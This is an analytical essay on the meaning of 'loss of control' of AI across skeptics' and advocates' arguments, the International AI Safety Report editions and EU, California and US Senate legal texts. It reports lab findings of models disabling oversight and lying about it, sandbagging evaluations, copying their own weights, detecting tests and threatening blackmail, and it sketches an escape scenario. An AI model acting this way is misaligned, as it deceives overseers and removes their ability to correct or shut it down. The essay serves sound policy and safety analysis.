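Swoboda and colleagues begin by pointing out loose vocabulary. They write that the researcher Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them, and that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. They find the same looseness in Bengio and other advocates. They propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for human extinction, since most of the current debate is about that. This makes the term clearer, but it leaves out a future in which everybody survives under machines that nobody can overrule. They acknowledge that philosophers such as Toby Ord also count unrecoverable dystopias as existential. Their paper defends the advocates, but its definition sets aside part of what skeptics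 are said to ignore.

One of the three arguments, which Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, bears directly on control. According to this argument, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, overconfidence and malice. Since there are good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, the argument goes, there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios.

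Swoboda and colleagues look for a danger that involves no failing. They imagine researchers who work separately and sensibly, but whose results combine into something hazardous. A skeptic can answer that poor coordination is a failing too, and so is carelessly delegating research to AI agents. But if "failing" is defined that broadly, every accident with any technology results from human frailty, and the advice to reduce frailty becomes too general to act on.

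People can lose control of AI passively, through careless delegation. A skeptic who lists careless delegation among human failings has therefore accepted, in effect, that people can lose control without a takeover. That skeptic can't call loss of control a myth, but can still argue about where to spend research money.

Swoboda and colleagues also answer the checkpoints argument from the Noema essay. They doubt that people could cut off a superintelligence's resources or switch it off once it exists, because it could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and keep copies of itself. This reply is fair, since the argument grants superintelligence for the sake of discussion, but it addresses only the takeover scenario. Their reply about the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, applies more widely because it identifies two problems that would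 remain even if no machine ever schemed against anyone. People would have to recognize a dangerous model in advance, and they would have to persuade competitors to hold back, though no leading lab joined the pause in 2023.

### Andreessen's toaster

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published one of the best-known skeptical essays in June 2023. In its central passage, he wrote that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

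Andreessen later defended a longer version of the argument on the Lex Fridman podcast. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to break down what the podcast's guests said about AI into conclusions and premises, both stated and unstated. In their reconstruction, Andreessen holds that the claim that AI could destroy humanity is extraordinary, and that the arguments for it contradict themselves and offer nothing testable. He treats claims without testable hypotheses as speculation, and concludes that arguments about an uncontrollable superintelligence destroying humanity are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

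Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for decades, holds the view that Andreessen attacks on the podcast, and Truong and colleagues pair the two. Yudkowsky describes an AI that trains on computers connected to the internet, finds a security flaw, gets out, leaves a decoy behind, and improves itself on machines that nobody is watching. Andreessen may well be wrong that there is nothing to test here, since researchers can at least check whether a model finds security flaws. But the counter-charge fails against his podcast remarks, because he is answering a detailed argument and his conclusion covers only the kind of AI that Yudkowsky fears.

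The counter-charge has more force against Andreessen's (2023) essay, which describes AI as owned and controlled by people, "like any other technology". He includes this in his description of what AI is rather than inferring it from the absence of killer robots, so he assumes what is in dispute. His point that AI won't come alive any more than a toaster will can't support the claim either. The agent that deleted Amazon's production environment wasn't alive, and the outage can be explained without supposing that the agent wanted anything.

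Still, Andreessen doesn't treat the refutation of killer robots as an answer to every worry. His essay discusses whether AI will kill everyone and whether it will ruin society under separate headings. His mistake about control is that he relies on an unsupported premise, not that he attacks a weak man.

### Gradual progress and jet engines

The computer scientist Yann LeCun gives a better argument, which Truong and colleagues also reconstruct. He expects human-level AI to arrive through gradual progress in memory, reasoning and planning. He sees no reason why intelligence should bring a desire to dominate, and he thinks designers can control how AI behaves. Engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements, and he expects guardrails for AI to improve in the same way. So he finds it implausible that a superintelligence will suddenly appear, escape control and drive people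 extinct.

Unlike Andreessen's toaster comparison, this argument gives a reason to expect control, which is that slow progress leaves time to fix things. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but a much weaker reason to doubt passive loss of control, which is itself gradual. The jet engine comparison has the same limit. People notice when an engine fails, and investigators look for the cause, but a ministry that slowly comes to depend on software it can't check may never have an obvious failure to investigate.

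LeCun states a conclusion only about the sudden scenario, so he doesn't overreach. But it would be overreaching to quote him as evidence that people will keep control of AI in general.

### If AGI is an illusion

Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) criticizes the idea of AGI, which many advocates do hold. Its conclusion is about how that idea affects policy.

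If AGI is an illusion, as Mueller's subtitle claims, a law whose only purpose is to prevent AGI is pointless. A rule about which live systems a coding agent may delete would still be useful, because an agent can be narrow, mediocre and out of control at the same time. The broad claim would therefore be no weaker. The passive route to the narrow claim would also remain, since people can become dependent on software that isn't general.

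The subtitle's charge of distraction is compatible with all of this, but it needs evidence about what governments and companies neglected. Swoboda and colleagues looked for such evidence and found little. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Funding for AI ethics organizations continued while talk of extinction grew. These examples show that present harms still got attention, though they might have got more without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.

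### Skeptics who keep control in view

Some skeptics about superintelligence do address control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but still count as normal in their sense. They object that both utopian and dystopian forecasts tend to treat AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

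"AI as Normal Technology" makes two separate claims, that people can keep control of AI and that they should. The paper presents "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. If companies handed over important decisions too quickly, the prediction would be in doubt, but under the prescription people should take those decisions back. Recommending control would be unnecessary if it were guaranteed.

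Later that year, Kapoor and several co-authors listed the views they shared with people who expect superintelligence soon, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). Both groups agreed that alignment remains unsolved, so safety can't rest on how developers train a model. Both wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously, to have independent auditors check developers, and to prevent AI from repeatedly improving itself with nobody monitoring it. These measures guard against losing control, and most of them make sense whether or not a takeover is possible.

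Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan later went further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. The counter-charge doesn't fit them, because they argue against a belief that many people hold, and they conclude that institutions should be reformed, not that control should be ignored.

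Advocates can still object to resilience as a remedy. Resilience means being able to recover, and loss of control in the narrow sense is by definition impossible or extremely difficult to recover from. Resilience might keep a small failure from growing into a permanent one, but it would do little once the loss was permanent. How much this objection matters depends on whether permanent losses usually start as small failures that somebody has time to catch. Kapoor, his co-authors and their critics can argue about that directly, without accusing each other of changing the subject.

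### The skeptics' reply

Skeptics can answer that they attack the takeover scenario because advocates present it to the public. The Center for AI Safety's statement mentioned no AI risk smaller than extinction, so it would be odd to blame people who replied to it for discussing extinction and leaving out smaller failures such as server outages.

Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* gives another reason. It suggests that the ideas of Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil, a Google futurist who looks forward to the technological singularity, would be fringe if executives and government officials hadn't taken them up. An argument that influences policy needs an answer even from people who think it weak. Aikin and Casey defended answering such an argument in the box turtle case.

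The reply succeeds when the case for a measure depends on the takeover scenario. For example, an advocate might want governments to halt the race to superintelligence because he believes a superintelligence would seize power. A critic who gives good reasons to think that it wouldn't, or that nobody can build one, has answered that advocate. The critic doesn't also have to show that coding agents are reliable, because their unreliability wasn't the advocate's reason for a halt.

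An argument against the takeover scenario fails when a critic uses it against measures that have other justifications. The pause letter asked for outside audits, liability when AI causes harm, and a halt to the largest training runs. A company whose software keeps deleting its customers' data gives people a reason to want audits and liability, even if superintelligence is impossible. A skeptic who dismissed all of the letter's proposals because machines don't want power would have answered at most part of the case for them.

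The reply also depends on describing the takeover camp accurately. In the 2023 TIME essay that made his proposal to bomb data centres famous, Yudkowsky was writing about enforcing an international ban on large training runs, so the target would be a data centre where people were breaking the ban. Tech Policy Press instead says he would go as far as bombing one that a superintelligence had taken over. His actual proposal is at least as alarming, but a critic has to answer it by arguing about treaties and war, not about whether a machine could seize a building.

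### Whether a wider definition closes the gap

If skeptics and advocates mostly talk past each other, their views should converge when both are asked about the same wide range of bad outcomes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports an experiment that seems at first to show this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group were all experts in the field, and the skeptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

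The institute asked the two groups to look together for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Neither group moved far towards the other. They expected that answering one of the best cruxes they found would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between them by only about one point.

They were much closer on a wider set of outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. But that question covered the next thousand years. The median estimates were:

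| Period | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | Concerned 20%, skeptics 0.12% | Not in the comparison |
| Next 1,000 years | Not in the comparison | Concerned 40%, skeptics 30% |

The concerned group's estimate is more than 160 times the skeptics' in the top left cell, but only a third higher in the bottom right. The bottom right cell uses both a wider definition and a different period, and their effects on the gap can't be separated without figures for the other two cells, which the comparison lacks.

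On a rough calculation that assumes a constant yearly chance of existential catastrophe, the skeptics' 0.12% by 2100 would grow to less than 2% over a thousand years, but they gave 30% for the wider set of outcomes. The change in definition may explain the gap, if they think population collapse or widespread misery is far more likely than extinction. They may also expect really dangerous AI to arrive only after 2100, which would make the disagreement largely about timing. Both could be true. To find out, the institute would have to ask about both sets of outcomes over the same period.

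In percentage points, the gap shrank only from about 20 to 10. The estimates are also outdated, since the participants made them before AI systems gained most of their present abilities.

Truong and colleagues offer more direct evidence on how much definitions matter. They took 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from the podcast, paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, and looked for the earliest premise on which the two conflicted. They found a disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. The earliest conflict was about a definition in 17% of those pairs, about causes in 37%, about forecasts in 27%, and about values in almost none.

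If the conflicts had followed how common each type of premise was, definitions would have accounted for under 4% of them. Definitions therefore start disputes nearly five times as often as expected, but in most pairs the two speakers would still disagree even if they used the same definitions. The numbers deserve some caution because language models did the sorting, and the 1,072 disagreements come from only 69 conclusions, so many of them repeat the same speakers' premises. The categories also overlap. LeCun thinks designers can control AI, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible. Truong and colleagues classify this conflict as a dispute about facts, but it could just as well count as one about the future.

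### Tools and agents

Truong and colleagues trace much of the dispute to whether people see advanced AI as something engineers design or something that emerges from a process they don't fully understand. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a similar contrast among AI researchers, between two outlooks he describes as "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 replied.

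People on the tool side tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that catastrophic risk is generally overstated. Those on the agent side tended to expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field grouped beliefs rather than people, so his results do not divide respondents into two camps. He linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that threshold one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents could therefore hold one part of an outlook without the rest. They would have good reason to, because whether AI has goals and whether people can turn it off are separate questions. For example, a hospital may be unable to switch off a scheduling program that has no goals, because the staff no longer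 know how to run the wards without it.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Field suggests that advocates should start by explaining such concepts. That may help, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes skepticism, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

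His figures do suggest that not all skeptics dismiss the whole concern. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

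## How the International AI Safety Report changed its definition between 2025 and 2026

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments wanted a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI (AI that handles many kinds of task) can do and what risks it carries. This led to a series of reports chaired by Yoshua Bengio. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued a *First Key Update* in October and a *Second Key Update* in November. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026.

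More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition. A writing team of over 30 decided its content after receiving comments from companies, civil society groups, senior advisers and a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United States had a nominee on the panel in 2025 but is not among the countries listed in 2026. The panel gave only technical feedback, and according to a disclaimer, the text may not represent the views of Bengio or any other contributor. The report is intended for policymakers but recommends no policies.

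The contributors disagree widely about AI. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 pause letter, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, were senior advisers to both full editions. A critic who says the report switches between definitions therefore has to show it from the text, not from what one contributor believes.

### Three wordings in two years

| Edition | What has happened to control | Prospect of regaining it |
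|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Society can no longer "meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents | Not part of the definition |
| First edition, January 2025 | AI operates "outside of anyone's control" | "No clear path" |
| October and November updates, 2025 | No definition | No definition |
| Second edition, February 2026: section on loss of control | AI operates "outside of anyone's control" | "Extremely costly or impossible" |
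| Second edition, February 2026: executive summary and glossary | AI operates "outside of anyone's control" | "No clear path" |

The May 2024 definition is the widest. It requires that society can't constrain some AI agents even once they are clearly causing harm, but sets no condition on how long this lasts. Elsewhere the interim report refers to "an irreversible loss of control", which suggests that some losses can be reversed. According to the same passage, even an irreversible loss need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

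The 2024 definition also differs slightly from the broad sense, because it requires society to lose control. A company that is unable to stop its own agent for a day has lost control in the broad sense, but the case doesn't meet the 2024 definition if the company's cloud provider could still cut the agent off.

In January 2025 Bengio moved to the narrow sense by adding the condition that there is no clear path back. The October update blurred this by defining control as the ability to oversee a system after training and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. Bengio and colleagues wrote there that models which behave differently during tests potentially raise the risk of "users, AI companies, or other actors losing control". Under the update's definition, a user who can't halt an agent for an hour has lost control, but a reader who remembered January's definition would think of a nearly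 permanent loss. The sentence is hedged enough to be true in both senses, but a policymaker would respond very differently to each.

### What "extremely costly" changes

The 2026 wording excludes some cases that the 2025 wording includes, because "impossible" is stronger than "no clear path", but it also includes some cases that the 2025 wording excludes.

Suppose an AI has copied itself into data centres around the world, and engineers know that switching them all off for a month would get rid of it. This is loss of control in the 2026 sense, because a month without data centres would be extremely costly, but not in the 2025 sense, because there is a clear path to regaining control.

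Suppose that for a week nobody knows how to stop the AI, until an engineer finds a flaw that lets her delete every copy in an afternoon. The 2025 wording applied during that week because there was no clear path to regaining control, but the 2026 wording doesn't apply because regaining control turned out to be easy.

The 2025 definition depends on what people know, and the 2026 definition on what regaining control would actually cost. An official in an emergency could apply the 2025 definition more easily, since she knows whether she has a plan but may not know what regaining control would cost. The 2026 definition is better suited to an investigator looking back, but it is harder to apply because Bengio and colleagues don't say how much is "extremely costly". A few billion dollars is ruinous for a company but small for the world economy.

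The 2026 International AI Safety Report also omits the words "hypothetical future" from its definition, though it still calls the scenarios hypothesised. This is an improvement because the 2025 wording, taken literally, meant that no actual event could count as loss of control.

### Passive loss moves to a footnote

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report explained passive loss of control in its main text. It noted that passive scenarios had received particularly little study, but most of its section on loss of control was also about active scenarios.

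The 2026 report's section on loss of control covers only active loss, a limit stated in a footnote. The definition still includes passive loss, since an AI can be outside anyone's control without resisting anybody. The report's layout may partly explain the limit, because the section is in a chapter on malfunctions, and in a passive loss every system may be working as its designers intended.

According to the footnote, the section on human autonomy "partly" discusses similar scenarios. There Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These results about individuals make it more plausible that an institution could become unable to work without AI, but they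 don't show how likely that is or whether the institution could recover.

The glossary defines passive loss of control as over-reliance on AI that undermines human control, whether or not that control can be regained. But it counts something as a "loss of control scenario" only if there is no clear path to regaining control. A country that relied too heavily on AI for a year and then recovered would therefore have gone through passive loss of control without a loss of control scenario.

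The main text has a more useful restriction. Bengio and colleagues separate loss of control from "current instances of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways", which they cover in a section on reliability. The agent that deleted Amazon's production environment would belong in that section. No earlier edition makes this distinction so plainly, and it removes the easiest way to equivocate, which is to count today's failures as small cases of the loss of control people fear.

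The same paragraph also carelessly describes scenarios in which control is extremely costly or impossible to regain as "particularly severe". This implies that there are milder losses of control, which the section's definition rules out.

### Who disagrees, and why

The 2024 and 2025 editions describe three groups of experts. Some find loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some think it merits attention mainly because it would be so severe. This third group sees a "low" chance of it in the 2024 edition and a "modest" chance in the 2025 edition. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues describe only two groups, those who find loss of control implausible and those who find it likely enough to merit attention, given its severity. An expert who gives it a 3% chance could now be in the same group as one who gives it a 90% chance.

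The explanation for why experts disagree also changed. The interim report attributed the disagreement to the lack of an agreed way to assess how likely loss of control was or when AI might have the necessary abilities. The 2025 report attributed it partly to evidence that is hard to interpret and extrapolate from, and a figure caption added that there was no standardised terminology for discussing the scenarios. The 2026 report attributes it to differing views about what AI will be able to do, what it will tend to do and how people will deploy it. It omits the caption's warning about terminology and doesn't mention that experts may be using different definitions.

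The section supplies a definition, but it summarises views that experts expressed elsewhere, in their own terms. A defender therefore can't use the definition to show that the experts disagree only about the facts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the Apollo Research study in which Charlotte Stix and colleagues compared the report's definition with the European Union's, had found three months earlier that the literature offered no common definition. Stix was also in the 2026 writing group, so the problem was known within the team.

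The omission of definitions matters, but they aren't the main source of disagreement among experts. In the podcast conversations that Truong and colleagues analysed, most disagreements began with a conflict over causes or forecasts, and far fewer began over definitions. If these podcast guests are typical of experts, the three causes named in 2026 account for most of the disagreement. The report could have covered much of the rest in a sentence on definitions, and warned readers not to compare two experts' probabilities before checking that they refer to the same event.

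The section itself shows why the warning is needed. Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about how likely and how severe loss of control would be, then contrast experts who find human extinction plausible with others who find such catastrophes implausible. Because that contrast is about extinction, it leaves out anyone who expects AI to escape control for good but still expects humanity to survive.

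The description of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction changed in a similar way. The interim report noted that the statement didn't explicitly refer to loss of control. Eight months later, Bengio wrote that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign it, which is probably true of many signatories.

### Whether the laboratory evidence supports the conclusion

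Much of the evidence in the 2026 section comes from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied files to new servers after researchers presented them as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A game-playing AI told another player that it had been silent because it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

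None of these is loss of control as the section defines it. Bengio and colleagues conclude only that systems show early signs of relevant abilities, "not at levels that would enable loss of control". They would have committed the fallacy that critics complain about if they had presented these as signs that AI was already escaping.

The International AI Safety Report also describes a large gap between the experiments and a real loss of control. Models that behaved this way typically failed in basic ways or got caught. A real loss of control would require several abilities to work together over long periods outside the laboratory. Copying files in a test is far from surviving determined attempts at shutdown.

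Bengio and colleagues also claim that for loss of control to happen, an AI must have the necessary abilities, must tend to use them against people's intentions, and must be in a setting that gives it the opportunity. These conditions help a reader judge what each experiment shows. If a model switches off a monitor after being told to succeed at all costs, that shows it can do so, but is little evidence that it would do so unprompted. Bengio and colleagues therefore discuss that experiment under abilities. Under tendencies, they cite an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you", and say it's unclear whether such cases foreshadow anything worse.

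The 2025 report gave only two main conditions for loss of control, an AI's abilities and the use of those abilities. The 2026 report added deployment as a third, which was a good change because operators control deployment more directly than the other two. An agent that can rent cloud computers has an opportunity to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

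So the charge of switching definitions is wrong about this section. The section uses the narrow definition throughout, has a different term for ordinary failures, and states what would have to be true for the laboratory results to matter.

The bridging claim in the 2026 edition is less well argued than the one in the 2025 edition. In 2025, Bengio explained why a system with the wrong goal might resist people. Most goals are harder to achieve when somebody can interfere, so a sufficiently capable system has a reason to prevent interference. An AI whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't fetch coffee while off. Some mathematical models support this reasoning, but Bengio also explained why they can't show that resistance is likely in practice. Some key models treat every way an AI could generalise from its training as equally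 likely. More fundamentally, many rely on concepts, such as an AI's "goals", that researchers don't yet understand well and can't directly observe in general-purpose AI.

The 2026 section leaves out the mathematics and the objections to it, and mentions only that a misaligned system might resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. The 2025 edition better explains why anyone would expect this and gives better reasons to doubt it.

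The 2026 International AI Safety Report did improve one term. The 2025 report listed planning, persuasion and general research ability among "control-undermining capabilities", which made a model that got better at planning a project seem closer to escape. The 2026 report mostly calls them relevant capabilities, which doesn't assume that they undermine control and leaves whether they do to the evidence.

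### What the summary and the press left out

The 2026 executive summary is worded less carefully than the section it summarises. It keeps the old phrase "no clear path to regaining control" but drops the restriction to active loss of control. It also states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks".

The section supports that statement for active loss but not for passive loss, which only requires an AI to be useful enough that people stop checking its work and depend on it too much. That can happen even if the AI doesn't plan, deceive or copy itself. A minister who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that experts had looked at loss of control in general and found that today's systems can't cause it, when they had looked only at active loss.

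This is the mistake skeptics are accused of making, because it moves from "AI can't yet take over" to "people can't yet lose control". It is surprising in a report that critics are more likely to suspect of alarmism. The most likely explanation is careless editing, because the glossary also has the old wording.

The 2026 report also makes the statement without indicating how many experts agree with it. The 2024 report described "broad agreement" among experts that existing systems posed no significant risk of this kind, and the 2025 report described "broad consensus" that they lacked the necessary abilities.

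Press coverage changed the finding further. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology news site, described AI systems as better at operating autonomously, "although the risk of loss of control still exists". A reader would take this to mean that today's systems pose the risk, but the summary states the opposite. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, kept "hypothesized" but dropped "extremely", writing that regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. Many ordinary computer failures are expensive to fix, so this omission removes much of what separated the definition from them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on a legal blog, did keep reliability and loss of control in separate paragraphs.

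The heise sentence makes the danger sound more immediate, while the executive summary makes the finding sound more reassuring than the evidence allows. Neither seems intended to promote a particular view.

### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark also helped write the 2025 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The *Second Key Update* cites it on how little is known about whether safeguards work in practice. A new edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), appeared in July. Its section on assessing loss-of-control risk is separate from those on evaluating AI systems and assessing their safety, and takes up about one page of a ten-page chapter on risk assessment.

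The choice of definition affects what researchers study. A team that started from "no clear path" would ask whether anyone had a tested plan for shutting down a runaway system, while a team that started from "extremely costly" would estimate the damage from the shutdown, including which hospitals and banks would stop working. If either team studied only active loss, it would have no reason to examine a ministry that can no longer function without AI.

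### What later evidence has overtaken

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so its statements about what AI cannot do describe the systems of that time. The first edition was out of date before it came out. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and by the time it appeared in January, OpenAI had announced o3, a model that made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio had until recently thought such a breakthrough was out of reach, and he added a note saying that AI had gained abilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

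One subheading in the section on loss of control describes long-term autonomous operation as "not yet feasible". Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, though the length of tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to the October update, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person over two hours. Even if the pace stayed the same, that length would quadruple in fourteen months. In 2026 Axios described leaps in autonomy, hacking ability and AI-assisted research, all of which the section treats as relevant to loss of control. Readers can therefore no longer rely on the subheading to describe current AI.

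The section's reassurance that misbehaving models typically fail or get caught also warrants caution, because it depends on how models behave in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, and warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

If a model picks up signs that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In 2025, Bengio compared this to training a dog. A dog scolded for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off it only while its owner is at home.

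Greater ability alone isn't loss of control under any edition's definition, since people can still control a very capable system. In 2026, Bollinger and colleagues judged that systems had not fully shown the abilities needed for a takeover, but thought the gap was narrowing fast. Anyone who quotes the February 2026 finding that current systems lack those abilities should therefore give its date.

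## Legal definitions in the European Union, California and the US Senate

The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies, so a company can ignore the report's definition of loss of control without breaking any rule. Three legal texts from 2025 use the term in setting duties for companies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but helps companies comply with a binding law. California's Senate Bill 53 is in force, while the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate, has not passed.

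### The European Code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to give those companies one way to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign and follow it face less paperwork than those that prove compliance by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Under the timetable in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency AICEP, the EU's AI Office can enforce the underlying rules for new models from August 2026 and for older models a year later.

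The Code describes loss of control as the risks that arise when people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). This is the broad sense, because it doesn't matter how long people lack the ability or whether anyone gets hurt. The Code mentions irreversibility only in a general list of features that contribute to making a risk systemic, so a risk can qualify without it. The Code also sets no threshold for "reliably", and no current model follows instructions every time.

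Every signatory must assess four risks, even if its own search for risks doesn't identify them: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then sets measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

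The definition therefore determines only what a company has to look into. Each company sets its own tiers to separate minor problems from disasters, so two signatories can share the definition and still disagree about which models are too dangerous to release.

### California's undefined term

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It uses "loss of control" twice but never defines it.

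The term first appears in the statute's opening findings, beside hacking and biological attacks, as a way advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It appears again in a list of "critical safety incidents", which includes loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". A single injury meets that condition. If a frontier model steering a warehouse robot ignored a command to stop and broke a worker's wrist, its developer would arguably have to report a loss of control. The term can therefore cover an industrial accident, even though the findings associate it with catastrophe. This causes little trouble in the statute because what counts as an incident depends mostly on the injury condition rather than on the term.

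Catastrophic risk has a much higher threshold. It means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. One listed route to such harm is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", a phrase the statute doesn't define either.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. By default, they also send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

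These duties have applied since January 2026, but officials still have choices to make about how to implement them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that those choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

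### Seven kinds of scenario

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal did define the term. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario", any one of which is enough. An AI system qualifies if it:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorization
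- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the last item mentions harm. Read literally, the definition counts it as a loss-of-control scenario when a chatbot writes 150 words after its user asked for 100. A court might avoid this result by reading "otherwise" to mean that the first six items are also examples of harmful behaviour, but the senators didn't say so explicitly.

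The definition would have little direct effect on anyone whose chatbot gave too long an answer, because the bill contains no duty to report incidents. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. They couldn't deploy a model without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

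One of the programme's tasks would be to collect data on how likely each model is to cause "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios. The definition is so broad that an accurate figure would be close to 100% for almost any model, since almost all of them will eventually disobey an instruction. The programme would also advise Congress on whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, and would draft options that include nationalization. The senators don't equivocate in the bill, because they use different words for these dangers. But a newspaper that reported a 99% chance of "loss of control" next to a proposal to nationalize AI companies would badly mislead its readers, even if it copied both from an official document. The department could prevent this by reporting a separate figure for each of the seven kinds.

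According to Congress's record, the senators introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, the day California's governor approved SB 53, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

### Why lawmakers want breadth

If companies had to report a loss of control only once it was irreversible, the report would come too late to be of much use. California's legislators wrote that timely reports let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. The drafters of the European Code say companies need to keep records before anything serious happens, because clues to the cause of a serious incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the company notices.

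These are good reasons for a broad duty to report, but weaker reasons for a broad duty to assess. A company can estimate the chance of a permanent loss of control years before one happens, so a duty to assess could use the narrow sense and still apply before such a loss.

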